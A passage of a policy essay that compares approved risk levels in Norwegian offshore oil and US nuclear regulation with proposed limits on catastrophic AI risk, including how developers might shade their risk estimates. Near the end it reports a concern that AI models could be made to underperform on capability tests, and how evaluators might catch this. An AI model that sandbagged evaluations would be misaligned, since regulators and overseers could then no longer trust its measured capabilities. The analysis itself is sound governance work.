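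The companies had kept the limit for the average worker unchanged for more than 20 years. Over that time, Vinnem writes, the risk in the industry fell by almost a factor of ten, judging by statistics on fatal accidents. Production platforms had 13 deaths between 1981 and 2000 but only two fatal accidents between 2001 and 2020. On mobile units, deaths fell from 10 to three. (These counts alone show a smaller drop than tenfold, but they don't adjust for changes in the number of hours worked.)

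Disasters are so rare that fatality counts leave out most of the danger from them. By 2021, no major accident on a Norwegian installation had killed anyone for more than 35 years. Vinnem therefore also gives an estimate that includes the risk of disasters. The table compares this estimate with the companies' limit and shows how many deaths a year each rate would imply for production platforms, where people spent 55.5 million hours in 2020.

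| | Deaths per 100 million hours | Expected deaths a year at 2020 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' limit for the average worker | 10 | 5.6 |
| Estimated risk, including major accidents | a little over 1 | about 0.6 |

Vinnem says the limit corresponds to about one death every two years, but this seems to be a mistake, because that frequency would give a rate of about 1, not 10.

Production platforms were therefore nearly ten times safer than their operators' own limit required. Their risk kept falling after they met the limit and didn't rise back to it. If companies always stopped reducing risk once they met an approved level, Norwegian platforms would not have become this much safer.

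However, the figures don't show that the limit caused the improvement. The limit was so loose that it had little or no influence on how companies designed and ran conventional platforms. Vinnem credits other rules with making up for this, including the government's own design limit of 1 in 10,000. Norway also has technical requirements that a company can't use a risk analysis to avoid, such as free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and large firefighting systems on every installation. Better technology probably helped too. Norwegian operators had reasons besides the limit to keep reducing risk, and nobody knows how much further they would have reduced it under a stricter one.

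Vinnem finds that the risk of oil spills hasn't fallen as clearly as some other risks. It also looks no lower in the northern seas than in the North Sea, despite the damage a large spill could do in the northern seas. After the oil price collapsed in 2014, the regulator warned several times that cost-cutting had led to a large increase in serious incidents. The companies' risk criteria hadn't changed, so they can't explain the increase, but they were too loose to have prevented it.

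Both sides of the Norwegian debate also see signs that companies are drifting toward their risk limits. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that engineers once built very robust platforms because they had little experience and couldn't calculate the risk precisely. Now that they can, companies are under pressure to remove the excess strength, and can cite the acceptance criteria to justify it. The evaluators ask whether anyone would build Troll A, a platform from that earlier period, as robustly today. Better measurement has reduced the safety margin a cautious company needs. Their account is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

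Vinnem worries about a "good enough" attitude in the offshore industry. The industry has developed a simpler method of risk analysis for conventional designs, and argues in the method's documentation that it should deliver the same level of safety as today. The project's leaders told Vinnem that the new method gives no less attention to reducing risk than traditional analysis does, though they partly conceded that traditional analysis gives it too little. Vinnem had also found in 2006 that some companies were using cost-benefit analysis to show that they didn't need to adopt an accepted safety practice.

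This last finding is one reason Vinnem now advises against abolishing the limits. Without them, more companies might use cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. The companies have also changed since 2001, when large, experienced international companies ran all the production platforms. Most of today's operators arrived after 2005, and Vinnem considers them more concerned with costs and less willing to contribute to shared safety work. A system that relies on companies to look for improvements may therefore suit them less well than it suited the earlier operators.

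### The follow-up in 2023

The regulator next asked for a comparison of four options. It could stop requiring criteria, set a few itself, keep the current system with better methods, or make the criteria stricter over time. Vinnem preferred the last option. Under his proposal, an operator would have to submit its criteria with its plan for a new oil field, and could lose approval for the whole plan if the criteria were too weak.

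In *Risikoakseptkriterier*, Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) rated each option on a five-colour scale for qualities such as continuous improvement, flexibility and clarity. They judged that the current system "cements" the level of safety and does not encourage improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in deaths, unless they mean that something other than the system caused it. They expected steadily stricter criteria to encourage improvement, but feared a game with numbers in which money would go to whatever the criteria measure, so that the worst platforms would improve while the best were held back.

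No option was clearly best. Aven and colleagues note that this could be a reason to keep the current system, since changing the rules is slow and has its own risks. They didn't recommend an option, because the choice depends on how much weight each quality deserves. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2020 evaluation, and they acknowledge that another team might have scored the options differently. Stricter criteria would have scored better if the team had believed that risk is an objective quantity that analysts can estimate precisely.

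The regulator, now called Havtil, says the comparison in its *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* is part of the basis for its further work on the subject. Changing the rules might make little difference, because Ersdal predicts in a presentation that companies would probably keep using their criteria much as before under any of the systems, even if the law no longer required them.

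### American workplace limits from around 1970

The companies in Norway left their own limits unchanged, and the US government has done the same with most of its limits on chemicals in workplace air. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and let it adopt existing standards without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 OSHA adopted several hundred exposure limits, most of them from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968.

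The association kept revising its list, but most of the legal limits didn't change. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten 212 of them and add 164 new ones in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible. OSHA says that many of its limits are outdated and don't adequately protect workers' health. It publishes stricter limits from other organisations next to its own and recommends that employers consider using them.

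An employer can therefore comply with the law while exposing workers to a level that the regulator considers unsafe. Only some employers do this. When OSHA tightened its limit for silica dust in 2016, it estimated that about 2 million construction workers were exposed to the dust, more than 840,000 of them above the new limit. More than half were already within the new limit, even though the old limit for construction was about five times higher. This may be weak evidence of their employers' caution, since many construction workers cut stone or concrete for only part of the day.

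The main American producer of beryllium, a light metal that can cause an incurable lung disease, asked for a stricter legal limit on workers' exposure to it. The existing limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre dated from the 1940s, and researchers had found that workers were falling ill at exposures below it. In 2012 the producer, Materion, joined the United Steelworkers union in asking OSHA to cut the limit to a tenth of that level, and OSHA did so in 2017. Materion had its own reasons for asking, since it had faced lawsuits over the disease and a legal limit would also bind the many other firms that work with the metal.

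## What happened after governments set numerical goals for nuclear accidents?

The US nuclear regulator published the probability of a disaster that it considered low enough, whereas Norway's offshore operators chose most of their own risk limits. This makes nuclear power the closest precedent for an approved level of catastrophic AI risk. Reactor disasters are also too rare for anyone to work out their probability by counting past ones. If each of the roughly 100 American reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that damages its core, there would be about one such accident a century. Regulators and plant owners therefore have to estimate the probability with models, as regulators and developers would for most AI catastrophes.

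In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each one happens. They then multiply each frequency by the chance that the plant's safety systems and staff fail to prevent core damage. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 50 years, and its backups have a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. That sequence adds 1 in 250,000 per year to the core-damage frequency, which is the total for all sequences.

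### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for putting numbers on reactor risk until 1975. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the agency's advisory committee recommended numerical goals.

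The committee's 1980 proposal paired each goal with a higher limit that no plant could exceed. Plants that met the goals would still have had to make improvements costing up to $1 million for each cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death. The commission's final policy of 1986 contained neither the upper limits nor the cost test. Its goals were that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people living within ten miles. EPRI's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a paper from the power industry's research body, converts these goals into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

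A trial version of the policy in 1983 limited core melts to fewer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commission dropped this limit in 1986 but brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". EPRI describes a later check that the benchmark was strict enough. In the worst category of accident studied at one plant, a person living nearby had about a 0.4% chance of eventually dying of cancer. Multiplying 0.4% by the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 gives a yearly risk of 1 in 2.5 million, a fifth of what the cancer goal allows.

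None of these figures is a legal limit. The commission thought risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Instead, it licenses plants under detailed engineering rules and presumes that a plant which follows them protects the public adequately. It uses the goals to help judge whether the rules are good enough. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists 1 in 10,000 as an objective in the United States and Japan, but as a limit for existing plants in Hungary and Switzerland.

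Most American plants had little to do to meet the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant for a risk study, and in the results all the boiling-water reactors and more than 90% of the pressurised-water reactors were below it. Their later record therefore mainly shows what plants do when they are already below an approved level.

### Fewer shutdowns, lower doses and lower estimates

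U.S. nuclear plants kept improving. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, says that the average estimated core-damage frequency has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s.

NEI also ran the NRC's models of six common reactor designs twice each, once with equipment and accident data from before the mid-1990s reforms and once with current data. The table shows the results as a percentage of the 1 in 10,000 benchmark.

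| Reactor design | With older data | With current data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse four-loop | 98% | 15% | 6.8-fold |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 75% | 21% | 3.5-fold |
| Combustion Engineering | 66% | 13% | 5.1-fold |
| General Electric BWR 6 | 46% | 10% | 4.6-fold |
| General Electric BWR 4 | 13% | 5% | 2.7-fold |
| General Electric BWR 5 | 13% | 4% | 3.1-fold |

The estimated risk of the two designs that started at about an eighth of the benchmark still fell by roughly two-thirds.

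Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a model. American reactors had 285 unplanned shutdowns in 1988, 80 in 1998 and 48 in 2019. NEI reports that the average worker's radiation dose fell by a factor of eight over 40 years. NRC, the regulator, also reports improvement in its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), with almost zero significant events a year for more than 25 years and workers' doses at a small fraction of the 1985 norm.

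Radiation doses at American nuclear plants have kept falling under a fixed limit, but the plants have also had a legal duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", well below that limit. The decline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that doses would keep falling under a limit alone.

The regulator's researchers are also less positive about safety trends than the industry lobby. NEI writes that every performance indicator kept by the NRC and by the industry's own inspection body had improved over 20 years. But in one of NEI's charts, the share of reactors that met the availability goals for their standby safety systems fell from 98% in 2004 to 97% in 2018. Thaggard's *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* reviewed 51 measures for the NRC's research office. Eight had improved, one had worsened (the time taken to restore outside power after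 losing it), and 32 had not changed. The rest appeared favourable. Many of these measures concern studies, orders and models, so the results aren't directly comparable with NEI's.

Thaggard also found that safety improved less after 2000 than in the decade before. The shutdown figures show the same pattern. They fell 72% in the ten years to 1998 and 40% in the next 21 years. Progress may have slowed because plants were comfortably below the goals, or because they had already made the easy improvements.

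### How much of the fall is real?

The tenfold drop reflects both safer plants and better models. In NEI's comparison of six designs, which holds the models fixed and changes only the data, the average improvement is 4.3-fold. If those designs represent the industry, the remaining factor of about 2.3 came from something other than the data. Some of it is probably a real safety improvement too, because the comparison leaves out new equipment and better procedures. The rest comes from analysts replacing cautious assumptions with more realistic ones, which doesn't make plants safer.

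Risk estimates also depend on which years of data are used. The NRC's models use industry-wide failure rates, and earlier studies typically used data going back to 1998. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the 2020 update used only the latest 15 years in response to industry comments. This describes current performance fairly, but it lowers the estimates when older years were worse, and a short record can easily miss a rare failure.

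A larger problem is that the industry's trend covers only internal events, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. It leaves out earthquakes, floods from outside the plant and other external hazards, which Thaggard warns can add significantly to the risk. As a made-up example, suppose a plant's internal risk fell from 10 to 1 in 100,000 while its external risk stayed at 3 in 100,000. The chart would show a tenfold improvement, but total risk would have fallen only about threefold, from 13 to 4 in 100,000.

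### Why plants kept improving below the goal

Preventing unexpected reactor shutdowns is good for both profit and safety, because a shutdown stops electricity sales and puts demands on the reactor's safety systems. American reactors were able to run 62.7% of the time in 1980, 91.1% in 2000 and 93.4% in 2018. In NEI's comparison, the largest gain came from fewer events that could start an accident (a factor of 3.0), followed by more reliable equipment (2.1).

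This fits the pattern in the trucking firms, which polluted less when doing so also saved them money. It also suggests that safety will improve least where the improvements don't help a company earn more. For example, a higher sea wall doesn't help a plant sell more electricity in an ordinary year, so a company that invests only in reliability will neglect it.

**An accident at one plant affects the others.** In its 1986 policy, the NRC warned that a severe accident could erode public confidence and destabilize the whole industry, even if it harmed nobody outside the plant. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan affected American plants too, because the NRC then ordered them to prepare for a long loss of power and to install better instruments in their spent-fuel pools. Each owner therefore has reason to worry about the worst-run plant as well as its own.

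**The industry inspects itself.** Chief executives of nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates plants and sets goals that go beyond the regulator's rules. In 2000, American plants met or beat the industry's goals in all ten categories that had them, and the industry then set new goals for 2020. By 2018, the lower-quartile plant scored better on INPO's overall index than the median plant had in 2006. However, these figures come from INPO and the Nuclear Energy Institute, and there was no similar group of reactors without INPO to compare them with.

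**Regulators kept inspecting.** At least two NRC inspectors work at every site. Since 2000, the agency has also graded each plant's performance and inspected the weaker ones more. It set most of the thresholds for a good grade so that about 95% of reactors would have met them in 1997–98. In the first year, about three-quarters of plants were in the top category overall, and by the end of 2019 all of them were. The agency also kept adding rules, including one in 1988 that required plants to prepare for a total loss of power. Thaggard names that rule as a possible cause of the improvement.

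American plants thus had commercial, reputational and legal reasons to reduce risk. Nobody has separated the effects of these pressures, and the numerical goals may have contributed little. But the record shows that risk can keep falling after a government publishes an acceptable probability of an accident, where other pressures remain strong.

One of those pressures may now weaken. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months, and officials said in March that they were on track to meet the 23 November 2026 deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). In June, Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reported that the changes extend to the inspection programme. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that a proposed licensing rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The order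 also told the agency to reconsider the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the NRC proposed revised radiation rules in July, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If plants' results get worse under lighter oversight while the safety goals stay the same, that will be good evidence that inspection mattered more than the goals.

### How a goal can create slack

The NRC can allow plants below the benchmark to increase their risk slightly. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency approved in the late 1990s, explains how an owner can use risk estimates to request changes to its licence conditions. When deciding whether to accept a small increase in core-damage frequency, the agency considers whether the plant's total is near the benchmark. Owners have used such changes to keep safety equipment out of service longer for maintenance.

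In NEI's comparison, safety equipment was out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more often than before, mainly because of these longer allowances. This is a small case of drifting, which the regulator permitted. But NEI argues that the extra maintenance also made the equipment less likely to fail, and that risk fell overall.

The same happened with fire safety. About half of American plants chose a newer set of fire rules that relies on risk estimates. Compared with a plant that follows the older rules, about half of these plants reported a decrease in risk, and some reported an increase within what the guide allows. NEI says that their combined risk fell by roughly 50%, because almost all of them made physical changes after studying their plants more closely.

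Gordon and colleagues' survey shows that regulators differ in whether they let plants raise their risk. Hungary permits no plant change that does so. South Korea allows a plant whose annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 to raise it by up to 1 in a million, forbids increases above 1 in 100,000, and closely reviews those in between.

The goals also limit what the regulator can require. Under the backfit rule, the NRC can order any change that a plant needs for adequate protection, whatever it costs. To demand more than that, it must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. Travers (2000), then the agency's top staff official, writes in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the NRC isn't allowed to require a change that fails these tests.

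In 1990 the commission told its staff that the safety goals define "how safe is safe enough" and indicate how far to go in proposing improvements. Travers calls the goals "not limits, but something to strive to attain". For a plant that has already attained them, though, they mostly give the regulator a reason not to ask for more improvements.

The screening test makes this concrete. Under the NRC's guidelines, a change clearly brings a substantial increase in safety if it cuts core-damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000. The Westinghouse design in the table now has a total of only 15% of that, so even a measure that removed all of its internal risk wouldn't clearly qualify. Smaller reductions can pass, but some need a management decision first. As plants get safer, the regulator finds it harder to require anything more. (Britain's nuclear regulator also generally stops pressing for improvements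 once risk is below its "broadly acceptable" level, though the operator's own legal duty continues.)

This limits what the government can demand, but owners can still do more. The government has also gone past that limit when an accident changed people's minds. After Fukushima, the NRC treated preparations for a long power loss as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to weigh the cost. But it justified stronger containment vents under the cost test.

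At an NRC workshop in 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried that revised goals would become a reason to relax the rules. EPRI's 2018 paper could support such an argument. EPRI calculates that a plant exactly at the benchmark for large, early releases of radiation would pose a risk of early death less than 1/20,000 of the goal. It concludes that the frequency of such releases "may not be a very meaningful risk metric", because people would have time to evacuate. EPRI still wants plants to protect their containment buildings, but an owner could use the same calculation to argue against paying for more protection.

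### The Japanese debate

Japan is considering whether to adopt safety goals formally, and some of its nuclear experts fear that a goal could discourage further improvement. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual core-damage target of 1 in 10,000 would be pointless there because Japanese utilities already report frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Such an easy target would give them no technical or economic incentive to improve, and could encourage managers to believe that meeting it is enough.

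A much stricter target might not help. The Japanese regulator comments on utilities' risk assessments but doesn't rigorously verify them. If the government demanded 1 in a million, utilities could adjust their assumptions, perhaps unconsciously, until they got the required answer. Zheng and colleagues fear that risk assessment, which is most useful for finding weak points in a plant, would then become a paperwork exercise.

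Under one proposal, the government would set firm upper limits on the risk of death and on large releases of radioactive caesium. Each utility would then set a target for each plant below the plant's current estimated risk. For example, a plant with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 might aim for 1 in 100,000. Every ten years, the utility would update its estimate, choose a lower target and commit to physical improvements, so that it couldn't meet the target by changing its risk model alone. The regulator would review the plan.

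The paper makes a reasoned case but doesn't test it. It gives no example of a utility that cancelled an improvement because it had met a numerical target, and the American record is evidence against its claim that a target with a wide margin removes the incentive to improve. The proposal could also produce a ratchet effect. A utility that reduced its risk just before a review would start from a lower estimate and have to meet a lower target, so it might postpone the work or keep its starting estimate high. Zheng and colleagues guard against overly optimistic estimates, but a utility under this rule would sometimes benefit from overly pessimistic ones.

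They also criticise Regulatory Guide 1.174 for restricting the safest plants most, which would penalise them for being safe. This criticism applies better to South Korea's rule. If a plant's risk is below 1 in a million, the rule requires any increase to be smaller than the plant's existing risk, so the safest plants have the least room to increase it.

The low Japanese estimates may be misleading. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of similar type and age. The estimated risk averaged about 1 in 400,000 per year for the Japanese reactors and about 1 in 42,000 for the American ones. Neither the dates of the studies nor their treatment of flooding inside the plant could explain this roughly tenfold gap. Emergency equipment added after Fukushima explains some of it, but an earlier assessment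 found that one major addition, a specialised backup facility, only halved the risk.

Narukawa and colleagues think the input data are another likely cause. Japanese analysts often assume lower failure rates than American analysts do for parts such as pumps and emergency generators, sometimes by a factor of ten. The researchers didn't rerun the models with American data, so they don't know how much this affects the estimates. They conclude that a low estimate partly reflects the analyst's choices and shouldn't be read as a direct measure of safety. The actual risk at Japanese plants may therefore be closer to the 1 in 10,000 target than estimated.

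### What an estimate can miss

The Fukushima accident shows how a low risk estimate can mislead. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant lost all power, and several reactors suffered severe accidents, including core meltdowns and hydrogen explosions, according to APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020). A tsunami is an external event, so an estimate that counted only internal events could have been far below 1 in 10,000 without including this danger.

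Including tsunamis in the model doesn't remove the problem. Japanese utilities now estimate the risk of core damage from individual external hazards, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion per reactor-year. The chance of a mistake in the analysis is surely much larger. Suppose a plant's total modelled risk is 1 in 100,000 per year, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits a hazard with a 1 in 300 chance of destroying the plant each year. The plant's average risk is then about 1 in 5,700, which is worse than the benchmark. Cutting the modelled risk tenfold would reduce the average by only about 5%. Looking for the missing hazard would do far more for safety, but a goal for the modelled risk gives the owner no reason to look, because finding the hazard would raise the estimate.

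In 2008 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had opportunities to strengthen its tsunami defences but postponed the work. Zheng and colleagues argue that people stopped thinking about the remaining risk because of a "safety myth", the belief that a plant is safe if it complies with the rules. That is a form of ceiling effect, but the rules were engineering standards. Japan had only interim numerical goals and made little use of risk assessment, so the accident can't show that a published probability made anyone complacent.

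The American goals would also have missed most of the harm from Fukushima, because they cover only deaths. The radiation did limited direct damage to health, but the accident contaminated a large area and forced residents to leave their homes for years. The NRC considered adding land contamination and economic losses to its safety goals but left them out. EPRI calculates that a plant with one core-damage accident per 10,000 years would pose a cancer risk at least 70 times lower than the American goal allows. A fleet of 100 such reactors could have an accident about once a century that emptied the surrounding towns and still meet both health goals.

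## Do frontier AI developers face different incentives?

Frontier AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If a more capable model is also more dangerous before safeguards are added, a developer that does no new safety work will soon exceed a limit it used to meet. By contrast, a reactor or a paper mill operates in much the same way from year to year, so an operator that has met a limit can stay within it mostly through maintenance.

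### Holding risk steady takes more work each time

An approved risk level could keep a developer from reducing risk further even while its safety spending rises. In the worked example, reducing risk from *r*₀, its level with no safety effort, to *r* costs *k*·ln(*r*₀/*r*) a year, with *k* at $50 million. Suppose the approved level is 0.01% and each of the next two models raises *r*₀ tenfold. To stay at 0.01%, the developer has to add *k*·ln 10, or about $115 million, to its annual safety spending each time. After the second model, risk is still 0.01% and annual safety spending is about $230 million higher.

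Once scrubbers could meet the 90% rule, inventors mostly made them cheaper. That history looks less discouraging for AI because a fixed risk limit requires developers to remove a larger share of the risk as the untreated risk rises. To reach 0.01%, a developer has to remove 90% of an untreated risk of 0.1%, but 99% of a risk of 1% and 99.9% of a risk of 10%, so cheaper versions of the old safeguards won't be enough as the risk grows.

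Even without a limit, the developer in the example would spend more, because its preferred risk, *k*/*L*, doesn't depend on *r*₀. The limit matters more if new dangers are also harder to reduce. If *k* doubles, an unregulated developer lets its risk rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, while one under an enforced limit has to stay at 0.01%. As a product becomes more dangerous, keeping its limit fixed has much the same effect as tightening the limit on an unchanged product.

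This argument assumes that untreated risk rises with capability. Anthropic's safety framework makes the same assumption, according to Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. The assumption could be wrong if, for instance, better models made safety research so productive that new safeguards took almost no resources to develop. A fixed limit would then resemble the 90% rule again.

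A constant risk limit can also be too loose at first. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government could cap each company's existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI), for example at less than 1% a month. Three companies at 1% a month would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months. The group thinks a total risk of 40% may be achievable while the United States stays ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It expects that the monthly cap would have to be higher than the average monthly risk, because early models would pose less risk than later ones. Developers would then start well below the cap and could let their risk rise towards it.

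AI Futures Project favours a risk cap over its other proposals if the government can run one well. But it warns that a cap "may not adequately incentivize long-run safety research", which is close to the ceiling argument. A company can meet this month's limit by monitoring its current model more closely, while research that only improves safety three models later doesn't lower this month's risk estimate.

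### Detecting and punishing a breach

Even small fines on one paper mill led other mills to cut pollution. AI developers have more to lose, because a government that blocks a release can stop a company from selling its most valuable product. There are also so few frontier developers that inspectors could get to know each one well.

But mills could learn from another mill's fine because they knew what it was for. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria may keep a wide safety margin, but it may equally conclude that approval depends on politics and that extra safety won't help.

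Regulators can't measure catastrophic risk directly, as they can measure the waste in a sample of water. They have to infer it from capability tests, attempts to break the safeguards and how the developer deploys the model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in American and foreign rules for frontier models: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risk and mitigating risk. It is easy for an official to check that a company has published a framework, but much harder to check that its models' catastrophic risk is 0.01%.

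OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation leaves this problem largely unsolved. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the proposal gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess models.

### Why uncertainty may produce low estimates

A mill that can't precisely control its discharge aims below its permitted limit because it can't choose what a sample will measure. An AI developer that estimates its own risk chooses the assumptions behind the estimate, so uncertainty may give it less reason to aim below the approved level.

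Suppose a developer estimates the risk of a biological attack by multiplying five factors, such as the chances that someone tries, that they get past the safeguards and that they succeed in making the weapon. Given the evidence, each factor could be as low as half its central estimate or as high as double. If the developer uses the lowest value for every factor, its risk estimate falls to 1/32 of the central one. A model with a central estimate of 0.3% then appears to meet a limit of 0.01%. Reducing the true risk by the same proportion would cost about $173 million a year in the worked example, enough to hire many analysts to argue for the lower estimate instead. If better evidence narrowed the uncertainty in each factor to 20%, using the lowest values would reduce the estimate only by a factor of about 2.5.

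This can happen without anyone lying, because each assumption is defensible on its own. Current thresholds leave developers plenty of room to choose their assumptions. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that developers' thresholds all refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help towards a biological weapon. Each developer must therefore judge how much help is acceptable.

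Honest risk estimates can also be too low on average for the models that reach the market, because chance errors that push an estimate above the limit keep that model off the market. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, as assumed earlier, a model with twice the permitted risk has an 8% chance of passing. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance is 24%.

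A company could also manipulate the tests. AI Futures Project worries that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of how well the models can automate AI research. It thinks evaluators could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability emerges.

Independent assessors would restore some of developers' reason to keep a safety margin. AI Futures Project proposes giving several assessors the same access as employees and averaging their estimates, with the same weights for every company. A developer that can't predict or choose the result has to leave room for a bad one, as a paper mill does. But the group expects companies to press the assessors to find low risk, and says an institution that can withstand this pressure is hard to build. The assessors' independence largely determines whether uncertainty leads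 to a margin or to a low estimate.

### What customers see and pay for

Car makers have disagreed about whether safety sells. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. Three years later, Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let other manufacturers use the design. Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Arbel thinks an American AI company could do the same.

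Customers can compare developers' safety frameworks using *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores those of 12 developers against 65 criteria. But the scores rate what companies have promised, and a company with an excellent framework could still have a dangerous model. The comparison with Volvo is also weak for catastrophic risk, because a seat belt protects the person who pays for it, while preventing a catastrophe mostly protects people other than the customer.

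Some safety work also improves the product, as preventing unplanned shutdowns did for nuclear plants. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency that would pay for a chatbot less likely to give its customers bad legal advice. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for.

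This overlap makes progress harder to judge. Arbel cites research finding that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer can therefore report better safety scores with every model without doing extra safety work, and the scores may be a poor measure of the dangers that worry regulators.

Other precautions add cost without benefiting customers much. AI Futures Project's examples include paying for extra monitoring, forbidding models to reason at length in ways humans can't read, and using algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which suggests that competition need not make developers give up safety measures. But AI Futures Project also proposes reserving about 25% of a company's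 computing power for safety research, and competition is much more likely to make developers give up measures on that scale.

### Losses too large to pay

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, grants that developers already have strong incentives to avoid a catastrophe, because one would damage their reputations and could bring harsh regulation. Nuclear utilities are in a similar position, and American utilities kept reducing risk well below the level set by the safety goals.

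Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to take extra care to prevent a larger one. Insurance could make developers pay for more of the risk in advance, but conventional insurers struggle to cover such extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds as a backstop. Investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

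The worst AI catastrophes would hurt a developer even if a competitor caused them. A developer that holds back therefore gives up its chance of winning the race and still faces the risk its rivals create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds conditions under which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Under those conditions, the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect whether they wait or deploy. Liability that falls only on the responsible firm can deter that firm, if the law is well designed. A compliance defence would remove that deterrent, so it could do more harm in AI than in an industry where each firm mostly suffers from its own accidents.

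*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that many AI companies see falling behind competitors as a greater threat to their survival than a rare liability claim. If so, they will weigh the benefit of extra safety work against the delay it causes as well as its cost.

### The race for speed

Researchers have recently built several economic models of how much this race matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each devotes a larger share to speed. Firms might race even when they expect to lose by it "because other firms are racing," Wioletta Dziuda said in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

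*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to analyse a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much computing power to put into making models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning but increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

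| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race, each with 5% of its computing power on safety | 75% |
| One slows to the pace that would suit all three, and the others respond | 57% |
| All three race, but must put 25% of their computing power into safety | 54% |
| All three follow a common speed limit that delays the finish by up to 12 months | 47% |
| All three follow the common speed limit that is best for them jointly | 6% |

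Gan takes the 75% starting risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario and sets the strength of competition so that developers race at the assumed speed, so the numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. How much of the danger comes from competition also depends on the assumptions. At a starting risk of 75%, competition accounts for 39% or 91% of the gap between racing and the joint optimum, depending on which cause Gan removes first, with an average of 65%. At a starting risk of 25%, the average falls to 44%.

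Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, developers race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. An approved level could make this worse. A developer at the limit that finds a better safeguard can release the same model at lower risk, or a more capable one at the same risk. If only the more capable model would win customers from its rivals, the developer will use the whole improvement to go faster. Risk will then stay at the limit, even if its safety team does as much work as before.

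This isn't an argument against having a limit, because in Gan's model of the race, the chance of catastrophe is still 66% even when safety research is 25% more productive. That is far higher than any limit a government would knowingly approve.

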